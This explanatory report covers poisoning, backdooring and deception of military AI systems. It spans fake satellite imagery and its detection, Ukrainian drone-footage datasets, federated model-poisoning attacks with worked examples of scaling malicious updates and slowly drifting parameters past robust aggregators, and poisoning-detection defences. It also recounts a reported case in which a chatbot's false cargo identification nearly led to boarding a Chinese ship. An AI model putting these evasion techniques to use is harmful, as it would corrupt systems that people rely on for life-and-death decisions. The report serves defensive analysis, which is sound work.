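Some altered images are harder to call fake because they show real events. On February 28, the Chinese company MizarVision posted a colour picture of a ship burning at Iran's Konarak naval base. It closely resembled a picture that Vantor had released hours earlier from WorldView-1, a satellite that records only in black and white. Wood said that MizarVision had used AI to colour Vantor's picture. If he is right, the ship and the fire were real but the colours were invented. The picture would not have misled someone checking whether the ship was burning, but a model trained on it to recognise burning ships in colour would have learned from colours that an AI had guessed.

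Forgers sometimes make obvious mistakes. The widely shared picture of bombed aircraft paintings in Iran carried coordinates that made no sense, and the news agency AFP found in it an invisible watermark that Google's image generators add. But a missing watermark does not show whether an image is real. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) explains that an image without one may come from a camera, from a generator that adds no watermark or from a file that someone has re-saved in another format.

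### How well software detects the fakes

In *Deep fake geography?* (2021), the geographer Bo Zhao of the University of Washington and four colleagues made fake satellite images with CycleGAN, a network that learns to convert pictures from one style into another. Their collection, FSI, contains 4,032 genuine Google Earth images and 4,032 fakes. *An Overview on the Generation and Detection of Synthetic and Manipulated Satellite* (2022) lists scores between 95 and 100 percent for early detectors of synthetic images like these.

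In *Deepfake Geography*, Yerzhanuly (2025) trained two detectors on FSI and DM-AER, another collection of fakes from an older type of generator, and reached 95.11 and 87.02 percent accuracy. The test images came from the same two collections as the training images. A detector can score well on such a test by learning the quirks of one generator, or of one source of genuine images, and still be of little use on other images.

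Arndt, Dias and colleagues (2026), in *GDD*, designed a test for this weakness at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre. They collected 18,410 images, with genuine pictures from six sources and fakes from eight recent generators, and trained five detectors on some of them. They then tested the detectors on familiar material, on fakes from unseen generators, and on fakes from unseen generators together with genuine pictures from new sources. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the percentage of genuine images that the detector accepted, and the second is the percentage of fakes that it caught.

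| Detector | Familiar sources and generators | New generators | New generators and new sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 99 / 99 | 98 / 79 | 82 / 79 |
| DINOv3-sup | 99 / 99 | 97 / 72 | 93 / 72 |
| Co-Spy | 90 / 100 | 89 / 83 | 54 / 83 |
| SimLBR | 93 / 95 | 92 / 78 | 79 / 78 |
| UnivFD | 55 / 75 | 55 / 72 | 68 / 72 |

Excluding UnivFD, which performed poorly throughout, the detectors' overall accuracy fell from 94–99 percent on familiar material to 85–89 percent with new generators. They missed 17–28 percent of the new fakes. An adversary can choose which generator to use, so these figures are a better guide to detecting deliberate forgeries than the results on familiar material. Co-Spy also wrongly rejected nearly half of the genuine pictures from new sources. Such false alarms could be the bigger problem for an agency that keeps adding satellite companies.

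Even a fairly accurate detector gives many false alarms when fakes are rare. If a share $\pi$ of the images is fake, and the detector flags a share $s$ of the fakes and a share $f$ of the genuine images, the probability that a flagged image is fake is

$$P(\text{fake}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{\pi s}{\pi s+(1-\pi)f}$$

Suppose an agency collects 10,000 images from social media and 100 are fake. If AIDE performed as it did in the tests with new generators, it would flag 79 of the fakes and about 198 genuine images, so 29 percent of its alarms would be correct. If the genuine images also came from new sources, it would flag about 1,780 of them, and only 4 percent of its alarms would be correct. It would miss the other 21 fakes in both cases. The software can help an analyst decide which images to look at first, but its result for a single image is weak evidence.

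Arndt and colleagues also trained the detectors on the older collections. Those trained on FSI scored at least 98 percent on FSI's own test images but averaged 60 percent on other collections, where guessing would give 50. All five detectors did better on unfamiliar collections when trained on GDD than when trained on RSFAKE-1M, a far larger collection with a million images. The variety of examples therefore seems to matter more than their number. Detectors for ordinary pictures also do worse on images from unfamiliar generators. Pilavcı, Mallet and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-distribution AI-generated image detection with zero-phase deconvolution for residual whitening*, removed the noise patterns that mark individual sources, which improved detection of images from unfamiliar generators by 12.6 percent on average.

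The Tehran Times picture is a harder case because most of it was a real photograph. Arndt and colleagues tested how well a program called TruFor could mark the pixels someone had changed, using the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect result and falls with missed and wrongly marked pixels. After training on an older collection, TruFor scored 0.95 on that collection's test images and 0.27 on theirs. Training on GDD raised its score on their images to 0.80. TruFor still had particular trouble when someone had copied an object from one part of a picture to another, which is how a forger might add aircraft to an airfield.

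Zhao told SpaceNews that he expects detection methods based on visual flaws and statistical patterns to become less reliable as generators improve. The results for new generators are consistent with that, though they compare detectors at only one point in time.

### Images bought and images copied

An image that an agency buys from a satellite operator comes with a record of the sensor, the time, the exact location and each step from order to delivery. The operator can also sign the file digitally. Wood told SpaceNews that when this chain of custody is intact, nobody outside the company could have tampered with the image. Someone inside the company could still have done so, and decoys could have been placed on the ground before the satellite passed. Both deceptions are difficult, but they are dangerous because the buyer has little reason to doubt the image.

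A picture copied from social media seldom comes with a reliable record of its origin. Anyone who posted it could have altered the pixels or the stated place or date, and tests for AI-made pixels can't detect a false caption on a genuine picture. Leading vendors forbid customers to resell their images, so a supposed vendor image that comes through a stranger is suspect for that reason alone.

If a post with a copied picture names a satellite and a time, an analyst can use public orbital data to check whether that satellite was in position to take the picture. This catches careless forgers, but others can use the same data to choose a time when the satellite was overhead. Comparing the picture with a second one, as in the Niamey case, is a stronger check, but buying a second picture for everything that a system collects from the web would cost too much.

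In May 2023, a fabricated picture of an explosion at the Pentagon spread online and coincided with a brief market move before officials denied the story. A system such as Maven Smart System, which takes in social media posts as they appear, could receive such a picture hours before anyone checks it. None of the accounts of the war shows that a fabricated satellite image entered a military system.

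The Tehran Times picture shows an AI-generated image of a destroyed radar laid over an undamaged base in Bahrain. If an agency stored it under the caption "destroyed radar, Qatar", a developer who later needed examples of bomb damage could train a model on the fabricated damage.

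## Edge sensors and models updated in the field

Edge sensors such as drones, cameras and radio receivers work within the enemy's reach. The enemy can stage scenes for them to record and jam their video links, and sometimes recovers the devices. Many small military drones use the same cameras and chips as civilian drones, which anyone can buy and study.

Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, reports that Britain is asking companies for drone technology that still works when communications are degraded or satellite navigation is unavailable. A drone that can't rely on its communications link has to carry its model on board, so an enemy who captures the drone may also get the model.

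Janes describes a British-Ukrainian project to turn fibre-optic cables into AI-enabled sensors. Such systems generally measure how vibrations disturb the light in the cable. An enemy could fill the system's records with false supply convoys by driving empty trucks past the cable every night.

### What a captured device gives away

The model on a captured drone is often a copy of the one on every other drone of its type. An attacker who has the model file can develop white-box evasion attacks on his own computer. RAND's test on tiny images suggests that having the model would make an already strong attack only somewhat stronger. Edge devices may also be easier to fool because their limited computing power favours small networks. Xu and colleagues review experiments on overhead images in which shallow networks resisted adversarial examples less well than deep ones.

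A device's credentials are more useful than its model to an attacker who wants to poison data. A drone can prove its identity with a secret key stored in its memory. An enemy who extracts the key before the owner revokes it can send false video with a valid signature.

False data from the field can also strengthen a fault already in the model. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks on robots and vehicles that predict the results of their actions. It points out that after a backdoor causes a wrong prediction or movement, the system may store the outcome as genuine experience.

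A backdoor could make a drone's detector miss any launcher under a striped net, so that the drone's log records an empty field. The next model, if trained on that log, would learn from more examples of striped nets over ground wrongly marked empty, all supplied by the victim's own drones. Liu and colleagues therefore want developers to be able to trace logs, maps and recorded results to their source. They also warn that a compromised model used to generate artificial training scenes can pass its fault to models that were never trained on the original poisoned data.

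### Ukraine's battlefield footage

Ukraine has turned combat footage into training data. The Japan Times (2024) reported that OCHI, a nonprofit system that centralises video from more than 15,000 drone crews, had collected 2 million hours of footage since 2022. *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, reports that the government's platform, Avengers Labs, holds 5 million labelled frames of tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones. Most come from DELTA, the software Ukrainian units use to share battlefield information, and the ministry keeps adding new ones.

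Models trained on the collection are used at the front. One is the ministry's detector, which now processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month in DELTA. The ministry says it finds 70 percent of enemy targets but doesn't give a false alarm rate. Other models steer a drone in the last stage of an attack, after an operator has chosen the target, or let it search an area for targets on its own. LB.ua's *Британські оборонні компанії отримають доступ до української ШІ-платформи Avengers Labs* (2026) reports that more than 30 Ukrainian companies train models on the platform and that three of the resulting products are used in combat.

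Ukraine has a separate collection called Brave1 Dataroom, which runs on Palantir software. Its visual and thermal images of aerial targets come from material collected by service members, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. More than 100 companies have access (Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*).

Most of the published safeguards protect the footage from theft. In UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI*, a ministry official says that developers submit their training code to the platform and cannot copy the data. The platform follows guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and outside firms audit it every year. The ministry also checks applicants for sanctions and for ties to Russia. Livingstone adds that the data is anonymised and released after a delay, to protect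 troops who are still fighting.

None of these measures shows that an object labelled as a tank was a tank. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence calls its dataset "verified" in *Over 50,000 video streams monthly*, but the word could cover anything from deleting blurred frames to confirming each target with another source. In *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* (2026), developers told Euromaidan Press that battlefield data is very inconsistent in quality. One who builds drones for Ukraine's National Guard said the hard part was getting enough properly labelled and cleaned data. With more than 9,000 drones in the air and many terabytes of new footage a day, people could realistically examine only a small part of the footage.

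Some of the safeguards against theft also affect poisoning. The delay gives the ministry time to learn that a target was a decoy, or that the enemy had captured a drone, before companies train on the footage. But a company with no direct access to the frames can't search them for suspicious examples, so it depends on the ministry's checks. Anonymising the data could also make a later clean-up harder, because if one unit's cameras turned out to have sent false video, the ministry could remove that unit's frames only if it had kept a private record of their origin.

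An hour of staged video, sampled once a second, would add 3,600 frames, or about 0.07 percent of the Avengers collection. These frames would hardly affect how the model recognizes a common tank, but they could make up most of its examples of a new vehicle.

Labelling can introduce errors even without an attacker. If the labels came from the detector itself, the 30 targets it missed out of every 100 would enter the archive as empty ground, and the next model would learn to miss similar targets. Human labellers can prevent this, but the ministry didn't say in its announcement how much of the labelling is done by people.

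UNITED24 Media reports that Enabled Intelligence, an American company that also works for the NGA, has prepared 500,000 hours of Ukrainian drone footage for training AI models, so that buyers can save time by skipping manual validation. A foreign buyer who does so relies on the company to have caught ordinary mistakes and staged scenes.

### Sending footage or sending model changes

Ukraine's platform uses central retraining. Devices send footage to one place, where developers train a model and send copies back. The published descriptions don't show how often the ministry retrains the detector in DELTA, or who approves a new version before drones and analysts use it.

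In federated learning, footage stays on the device that recorded it. A server sends the current model to all the devices. Each device trains the model on its own recordings and returns only the change in the parameters. The server then averages these changes to make the next model. No armed force appears to have said publicly that it updates models in combat this way.

Sending changes to the model instead of video would suit low-bandwidth links, though. An hour of video at 5 megabits per second takes up about 2.25 gigabytes, while the changes to a model with 10 million parameters take up about 40 megabytes, at four bytes per parameter. The enemy also can't intercept footage that never leaves the device.

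The usual averaging rule is

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\,\Delta_k,\qquad p_k=\frac{n_k}{n_1+\dots+n_K}$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for the model's parameters in round $t$, $K$ is the number of devices and $\Delta_k$ is the change that device $k$ sends. The weight $p_k$ depends on $n_k$, the number of examples the device trained on. If the server doesn't check the $n_k$ that a device reports, a hostile device can gain influence by exaggerating it.

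Suppose 20 drones run the program that separates civilian trucks from launchers by length, with a threshold of 10 metres. They count equally, so each weight is 1/20. Nineteen honest drones propose to raise the threshold by 0.02 metres. The enemy controls the twentieth and wants to raise it by 1 metre, so that a launcher 10.8 metres long passes as a truck. If his drone proposes exactly that, the average change is small:

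$$\frac{19\times 0.02+1}{20}=0.069\text{ metres}$$

But he can multiply his proposal by 20 before sending it:

$$\frac{19\times 0.02+20\times 1}{20}=1.019\text{ metres}$$

The multiplication cancels the division by 20, so the threshold rises to about 11.02 metres and the launcher passes. In a neural network, the attacker multiplies every parameter change in the same way. When the honest changes are small, as they usually are late in training, the new shared model is almost exactly the one he wanted. He needs a good estimate of how many devices take part.

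With central retraining, the same captured drone could send only false footage, which would have to change the model as the attacker intended and still look plausible to a labeller. In federated learning, the attacker writes the parameter changes directly, and nobody at the server sees any footage. This is why many researchers, including Hershkovitz, treat this attack, called model poisoning, as a separate category from data poisoning.

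### Averages that resist outliers

The simplest protection is to limit the size of each change. If the server in the example capped every proposed change at 0.1 metres, the hostile drone could raise the threshold by only 0.005 metres per round. Other protections combine the proposals by a method other than averaging.

For each parameter, the median takes the middle value of the proposed changes. It stays within the range of the honest values if fewer than half of the devices are hostile. A trimmed mean discards the $b$ highest and $b$ lowest values for each parameter and averages the rest, which removes the extreme values if no more than $b$ devices are hostile.

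Krum, another method, compares the devices' complete lists of changes and gives each device a score:

$$s_k=\sum_{j\in N_k}\lVert\Delta_k-\Delta_j\rVert^2$$

The designer chooses $f$, the number of hostile devices the system should withstand. $N_k$ is the set of $K-f-2$ other devices whose changes are closest to those of device $k$. The server adopts only the change with the lowest score, which is the one closest to its neighbours. Krum requires $K\ge 2f+3$, so it can withstand at most eight hostile devices out of 20. It also assumes that honest devices send similar changes.

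The table applies each rule to the 20 drones and gives the change in the threshold in metres. Ordinary drones propose 0.02, and hostile ones propose 20. The last column has no hostile drones, but two honest drones with unusual data propose 0.5. These are calculations with invented numbers, not results from a test on drones.

| Rule | One hostile drone | Three hostile drones | Two honest drones with unusual data |
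|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.02 | 3.02 | 0.07 |
| Median | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Trimmed mean, $b=2$ | 0.02 | 1.27 | 0.02 |
| Krum, $f=2$ | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The trimmed mean fails against three hostile drones because it discards only the two highest values, and the third is still large enough to dominate the average. A designer therefore has to guess in advance how many devices the enemy might control, which is difficult because losses tend to come in groups. A unit that retreats quickly may leave several drones behind, and a flaw in a widely used camera could expose every drone that carries it.

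Hostile devices can also move the threshold without proposing extreme values. Suppose 16 honest drones propose changes spread evenly from −0.15 to +0.15 metres, so their median is zero. If four hostile drones all propose +0.15, the median of the 20 is +0.04. The threshold moves in the direction the enemy wants, even though every proposal is within the honest range.

### Honest units that look hostile

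The last column of the table shows the drawback of this protection. Every rule except the average leaves out the two drones with unusual data, even though they are honest.

Units in the field often have good reasons to send different changes to the shared model. A Ukrainian drone developer told Euromaidan Press that detecting a Shahed attack drone at long range is a different problem from tracking a quadcopter at 200 metres, and that thermal tracking at night differs from tracking with an ordinary camera in daylight. If 18 of 20 drones fly by day and two by night, the night drones will send large changes because the shared model works badly for them. If the server discards these changes, the model will stay bad at night. The server could also discard changes from the first unit to encounter a new disguise on enemy vehicles, although that unit's data may be the most valuable in the fleet.

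One solution is to compare each device only with similar ones. But if the server divides the 20 drones into four groups of five, Krum can withstand only one hostile drone per group. An enemy who captured two night drones from the same unit would exceed that limit. The server could instead test each unusual change on trusted night footage and keep it if the model improved, but someone would need to have collected and labelled that footage beforehand.

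Some federated systems encrypt each unit's changes to the model so that the server can read only their sum. This protects information about each unit's footage, but it also hides the individual values needed for defenses against poisoning such as the median, the trimmed mean and Krum.

### Slow poisoning

A model that learns from new data without careful checks can change quickly. Hershkovitz cites Tay, a Microsoft chatbot whose behaviour users quickly changed in 2016 by talking to it. A sudden change like this is easy to notice, but a patient attacker can spread the change over many updates so that each one passes inspection.

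Suppose the developer rejects any update that moves the parameters by more than a distance $\tau$ from the previous version. After $T$ accepted updates, the only guarantee about the total movement is

$$\lVert\theta_T-\theta_0\rVert\le T\tau$$

In the truck example, the limit on each proposal kept the hostile drone from moving the threshold more than 0.005 metres per round. Over 200 rounds, it could still have moved the threshold by one metre.

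Honest drones may stop this drift, because they also detect the threshold's growing error. If each of the 19 proposed correcting a tenth of the error in every round, the threshold would settle only about 5 centimetres above its correct value, where their combined correction (19 × 0.1 × 0.053 metres) would cancel the hostile drone's 0.1 metres.

Honest drones can correct only errors that appear in their own data. If a hostile drone slowly trains the model to ignore vehicles with a certain mark, and no honest drone has filmed that mark, no update will correct the error. Later updates from honest drones might not remove the backdoor either, because backdoors often survive training on clean data.

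A developer can limit slow poisoning by comparing every update with a trusted, fixed version as well as with the previous one. Suppose a detector starts at 90 percent accuracy on a trusted set of images, and the developer accepts any update that loses no more than half a percentage point from the previous version. Twenty updates that each lose half a point could lower its accuracy to 80 percent. If he also capped the total loss from the original at two points, he would reject the fifth update. A backdoor could still pass, since the trusted images probably wouldn't contain its trigger. He could also limit how far the parameters move in total, but a harmful change may move them less than useful training does.

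The trusted version also becomes outdated. Ukraine adds new training data every day, according to UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine's Battlefield AI Do?*, and both the terrain and Russian equipment keep changing. A test set from one winter would soon lack the newest vehicles, and a good updated model might differ greatly from the original. The developer would have to update both the test set and the trusted version from time to time, and each update could let false footage into the set he uses to check everything else.

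## From a wrong output to a wrong military decision

A model's wrong output usually has to get past several people before it leads to the use of force. Typically, an analyst reviews the model's alert, someone combines it with other reports, and a commander decides what to do. What can stop the error depends on the type of error.

A missed target raises no alert, so nobody reviews it. Only a source independent of the model can reveal the miss, such as a patrol, an intercepted message or an analyst checking a random sample of unflagged images. Misses are therefore the most useful error to an enemy who wants to hide, although Zhang and colleagues found that many of the attacks meant to cause them were impractical in the field.

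A false target is an alert for something that isn't there, such as a bomber painted on the ground. It has to pass through every stage, and any of them could stop it. In a wrong identity error, the model mislabels a real object, for instance by calling a bus a launcher. This is often harder to catch than a false target, because many checks only confirm that something is there. A radar image of the road would show a large vehicle where the model reported a launcher.

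### A day of alerts

Suppose a model searches 100,000 image tiles a day, and 50 of them hold a launcher. It finds 95 percent of the launchers and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the other tiles. The share of its alerts that are real is

$$\frac{50\times 0.95}{50\times 0.95+99{,}950\times 0.001}=\frac{47.5}{147.45}\approx 0.32$$

Before the data is corrupted, about 48 of 147 alerts are real. Corrupted data raises the false-alarm rate to 1 percent. The model still finds the same launchers, but only about 48 of 1,047 alerts are real, or 4.5 percent. Its overall accuracy falls just from 99.9 to 99.0 percent, so a developer who tracked only accuracy might see little wrong.

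The analysts would notice immediately. If each alert takes three minutes to review, 147 alerts fill one analyst's working day and 1,047 need seven analysts. A lone analyst who spent three minutes on each alert would review only 147 of the 1,047. If the alerts came in random order, those 147 would include about 7 launchers. The false alarms would keep the analyst from reaching the other 41 launchers the model had found. Reviewing every alert in one day would leave 25 seconds for each.

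Corruption that causes misses is much harder to notice. If the model found only half of the launchers and its false-alarm rate stayed at 0.1 percent, the daily number of alerts would fall from 147 to 125, which could easily pass for a quiet day.

Now suppose there are enough analysts. They accept 90 percent of the real alerts and 5 percent of the false ones, and a radar check then accepts the same percentages of the alerts they pass on. The table shows how many real and false launchers are left at each stage.

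| Stage | Normal day (real / false) | After corruption (real / false) |
|---|---|---|
| Model's alerts | 48 / 100 | 48 / 1,000 |
| After analyst review | 43 / 5 | 43 / 50 |
| After the radar check | 38 / fewer than 1 | 38 / 2 or 3 |

Analyst review alone isn't enough after the corruption, because more than half of what the analysts pass on is false. The radar check corrects most of this, but every check also discards some real launchers, and 12 of the original 50 are lost by the end.

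The last row assumes that the radar's errors are independent of the model's and the analysts'. If the second report came from a vendor who had run the same corrupted model on the same photograph, it might confirm all 50 false launchers. Whoever combines the reports can prevent this by tracing each one to its original image, message or witness, and counting reports with the same origin only once.

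The commander receives about 41 reports and can't tell which two or three are false. He can still limit the damage by choosing a step he can reverse, such as sending a drone to look or waiting for the next satellite pass, but that takes time. With help from Maven Smart System, US forces in Iran reached a pace of more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That is one target every 86 seconds on average, though many teams work in parallel.

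### Too much trust and too little

These figures also assume that analysts judge each alert the same way no matter how many are false, which is unlikely. In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003), Dzindolet and colleagues had university students use advice from an automated aid to look for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. The explanation made students rely on the aid more, even when their trust was unwarranted.

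Either reaction could help someone who has corrupted a model. A thousand false alarms a day might lead analysts to dismiss the 48 real ones. Or a developer might blame the false alarms on low winter sun, and the analysts would go back to trusting a model that was still corrupted.

Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on an identification task set in a national security context. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The study compared different people and didn't train anyone, so it can't show that a short course on AI would make analysts rely on it too much. Neither experiment used professional intelligence analysts, who have more practice but also heavier workloads.

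An agency could measure the problem in its own staff by slipping images with known answers into the queue, including some the model has labelled wrongly. It could also ask analysts to record their own judgement before they see the model's.

### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report prepared using AI circulated across the US military. It falsely stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on September 18, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

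Schuler (2026) writes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo, and the chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst used AI again to help write up the answer in the usual format for intelligence reports, and it went out to the military. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation.

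This account rests on four anonymous sources, only two of whom described the preparations to board. The Department of Defense has neither confirmed nor denied it. An official told The Daily Beast (*Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*) that the department doesn't comment on specific intelligence reports. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

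Some later accounts go further than CNN did. Homeland Security Newswire writes that the supposed components were going to Iran, but the more detailed summaries of CNN's report give no destination. A headline in TechRadar's *It almost started a war* uses the phrase "nuclear arms on board", but CNN's sources spoke of components.

The accounts also disagree about how the data reached the chatbot. Schuler writes that the system combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence, while The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* says the analyst fed it both. If the chatbot ran its own searches, an attacker could have reached it by planting a web page, but he would have had to fool the analyst first if the analyst chose the documents.

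The chatbot misidentified the cargo of a real ship, so a satellite image or a radar contact would have confirmed that the ship existed but shown nothing about the cargo. The analyst could have caught the error by comparing the chatbot's answer with the manifest. Later readers had less information to judge it by because, as Schuler notes, the familiar format made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. If the report had stated that a chatbot identified the cargo, they would have known what to check. CNN's sources said the military has no single standard for verifying AI-generated information, and TechRadar points out that nobody has disclosed which checks the report went through before it reached the boarding force.

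The analyst may also have been under pressure. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* reports that intelligence officials told CNN that analysts were under pressure to publish faster because of AI. Several sources also said that younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without enough scrutiny. Both claims are based on the sources' impressions.

### Mistake or attack

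None of these accounts alleges that anyone deliberately corrupted the chatbot or its data. *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China*, in Hindustan Times, mentions corrupted data only as a general fear that analysts have long held. One of CNN's sources said that similar "hallucinations", false statements that a model presents as fact, had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community, which makes an ordinary mistake more likely than deliberate corruption.

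But the analyst couldn't tell from the wrong answer alone what had caused it. The chatbot could have misread the manifest, repeated an honest mistake from a trade website, or repeated a lie that someone had planted there, and the same sentence would have appeared on the screen in each case. Few reliable pages exist on a subject like a minor cargo ship, so one planted page can be enough for its claim to appear in a chatbot's answer.

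Bayes' rule shows why. If $E$ is the evidence, the odds that an attack caused the error are

$$\frac{P(\text{attack}\mid E)}{P(\text{mistake}\mid E)}=\frac{P(\text{attack})}{P(\text{mistake})}\times\frac{P(E\mid\text{attack})}{P(E\mid\text{mistake})}$$

Suppose investigators believe that one in 50 serious errors of this kind comes from an attack, which gives odds of 1 to 49. If attacks and mistakes produce the same false sentence equally often, the sentence leaves the odds unchanged. Now suppose the investigators find that the false claim came from a website registered a week earlier, which is 100 times as likely after an attack as after a mistake. The odds of an attack rise to 100 to 49, a probability of about 67 percent.

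To find evidence of that kind, investigators need a record of the analyst's question, the documents the chatbot used, the version of the model and the full answer. They can then remove one document at a time and ask again. If the false claim disappears when a particular document is removed, that document probably caused it. If the claim persists with no documents, the fault more likely lies in the model. Investigators would have to repeat each test many times, because a chatbot can give different answers to the same question. Even if a document did cause the false claim, that doesn't prove an attack, since its author may have made an honest mistake.

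### Attacks on AI and strategic stability

The boarding would have been dangerous whatever caused the error. Homeland Security Newswire argues that a military that poisons an opponent's data may intend only to fool a targeting system, but could also cause economic losses, civilian harm and escalation.

*Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a RAND Europe study for the British foreign ministry, examines how attacks that disrupt, deny or manipulate AI in armed forces and critical infrastructure could affect strategic stability. Strategic stability is, broadly, the condition in which rival states have little reason to start or escalate a war. RAND argues that most research on AI and strategy assumes the systems work, so proposals for governing military AI rarely address sabotage. The study covers effects on credibility, escalation, trust and attribution, and recommends measures to make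 such attacks less likely and less harmful.

The ship is a useful test of all four, even though nobody has alleged an attack. If US forces had boarded it and found ordinary cargo, American credibility would have suffered, because other governments would have had reason to doubt the next US warning about a nuclear shipment. The boarding could have led to escalation within hours, because China had no way to see the chatbot's mistake and might have treated the boarding as deliberate. US commanders might have lost trust in accurate AI-assisted reports as well as bad ones. Attribution would have been difficult for the reasons already given, and a government under pressure to explain a disaster might have blamed a foreign attack without good evidence.

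The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, argues that AI's weaknesses are not fundamentally different from existing cyber risks, but that their consequences grow once NATO depends on AI to see, decide and act under pressure. It also argues that the offensive use of AI does not by itself raise or lower the threshold for nuclear war.

### Whether to keep using a suspect system

An adversary can benefit from falsely claiming to have carried out an attack. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) lists perceived capabilities, "whether they exist or not", among the things that affect deterrence, and perceived weaknesses could have a similar effect. If an adversary claims to have poisoned a detector, its owner can't easily disprove the claim, because a backdoor stays hidden until its trigger appears.

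Suppose a sound system brings a benefit $B$ compared with working without it, and a corrupted one does harm $H$. If $p$ is the probability that the system is corrupted, using it makes sense as long as

$$(1-p)\,B>p\,H,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p<\frac{B}{B+H}$$

If the harm is nine times the benefit, the force should stop using the system once $p$ passes 10 percent. An enemy who raises the force's estimate of $p$ from 5 to 15 percent, perhaps by leaking a single doctored training file, can therefore take the system out of service without altering the model.

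The owner can reduce the harm instead of giving up the system. If an independent check brought $H$ down to the size of $B$, the limit would rise to 50 percent. Without the model, analysts in the launcher example would have to look at all 100,000 tiles themselves. At ten seconds a tile, that would take 278 hours a day, or about 37 analysts. With the corrupted model, the work takes only seven analysts, even with ten times as many false alarms, provided that the model still finds 95 percent of the launchers.

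A force can't confirm the model's detection rate from its alerts alone. Analysts would also have to search some of the tiles it didn't flag. With only about one launcher in 2,000 tiles, a small sample would probably contain none, even if the model were missing many of them. Analysts would do better to test the model on recent images of launchers whose positions they know from other sources, although this test could still miss a backdoor.

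A suspect detector is therefore much safer as a guide to where analysts should look first than as proof that an area is empty. Commanders who send a convoy down one of two roads because it has no alerts are exposed to missed detections, which nobody reviews. They would be wise to send a drone down the road first, or to plan as though they had no detector.

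## Technical defences and what they guarantee

Cautious analysts can stop a corrupted model from causing a wrong decision, but developers can often stop the false data earlier. They can check files when they arrive, search the training set for poisoned data, train in a way that limits the damage and scan the finished model. Each defence depends on an assumption that some attackers can break.

### Hashes, signatures and provenance records

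A cryptographic hash is a strong kind of checksum, typically 256 bits long. Changing one pixel of an image produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. But an attacker who can replace a file on a server can often replace the hash published beside it.

A digital signature solves that problem. If the satellite operator signs the hash, a valid signature shows that someone with the operator's secret key signed this file and that nobody has changed it since.

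Ordinary processing breaks the match, because a contractor who cuts a signed image into tiles creates new files with new hashes. A provenance record deals with this by adding a signed entry for each step. One common design links the entries in a chain:

$$c_t=H(c_{t-1}\,\Vert\,e_t)$$

Here $e_t$ is the entry for step $t$, which contains the hashes of the input and output files and the program's settings. $H$ is the hash function, $\Vert$ joins two pieces of data, and $c_t$ is the code for the chain so far. If someone alters an early entry, every later code changes. An auditor with the original image and the program can also repeat a step and compare the results.

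Suppose an operator signs a raw image, corrects its colours, signs the corrected version and sends it to a labelling firm. If an insider without the key replaces the signed, corrected image before the operator sends it, the firm's check will fail. If he instead loads a false calibration file before the colour correction, the check will succeed, because the record correctly identifies the file the program used. Investigators could later use that record to find every other image corrected with the same file.

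Storing hashes is easy, since a billion of them take up only 32 gigabytes. Managing the signing keys is harder, because every supplier and device needs one and someone has to cancel any that an enemy steals. Developers must also decide what to do with unsigned data, because rejecting it all would exclude ship broadcasts and most of the web.

An attacker can defeat these checks by stealing a key, bribing someone who holds one or changing the data before anyone signs it. An attacker can also deceive the sensor without touching the files. A photograph of a painted bomber can have a perfect provenance record, and so can a position that a ship's receiver calculated from a counterfeit navigation signal.

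### Searching the training data for poison

Because signed data can still be false, a developer may search for the poison itself. Spectral signatures, a method that Tran, Li and Madry introduced in 2018, rely on a model often giving poisoned examples different features from clean ones with the same label. The developer trains a model on the suspect data and scores each image in a class:

$$s_i=\big((h(x_i)-\bar h)\cdot v\big)^2$$

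Here $h(x_i)$ is the list of features for image $i$, $\bar h$ is the average for the class, and $v$ is the direction in which the features vary most. Suppose 95 clean truck images lie at 0 along that direction and five poisoned ones lie at 10. The average is 0.5, so the clean images score 0.25 and the poisoned ones score 90.25. The developer removes the highest-scoring images and retrains.

The method fails if clean trucks differ more from each other, perhaps in colour, than from the poisoned ones. SPECTRE, a later version, estimates the normal variation and rescales the features to make the poisoned examples stand out. Activation clustering divides each class into two groups based on the outputs of the model's last layer and flags the smaller group. Trucks in winter paint could form the smaller group, so the developer might throw away clean examples of a rare condition.

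These three methods don't need examples that someone has verified as clean, but many others do. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) lists defences that need 100, 1,000 or 10,000 verified images, the last from a dataset of 50,000. One poisoned image among the 100 can make a detector do worse than chance. It is also hard for people to keep such a set clean. In a test the paper cites, 48 professional annotators missed over 86 percent of clean-label poisons.

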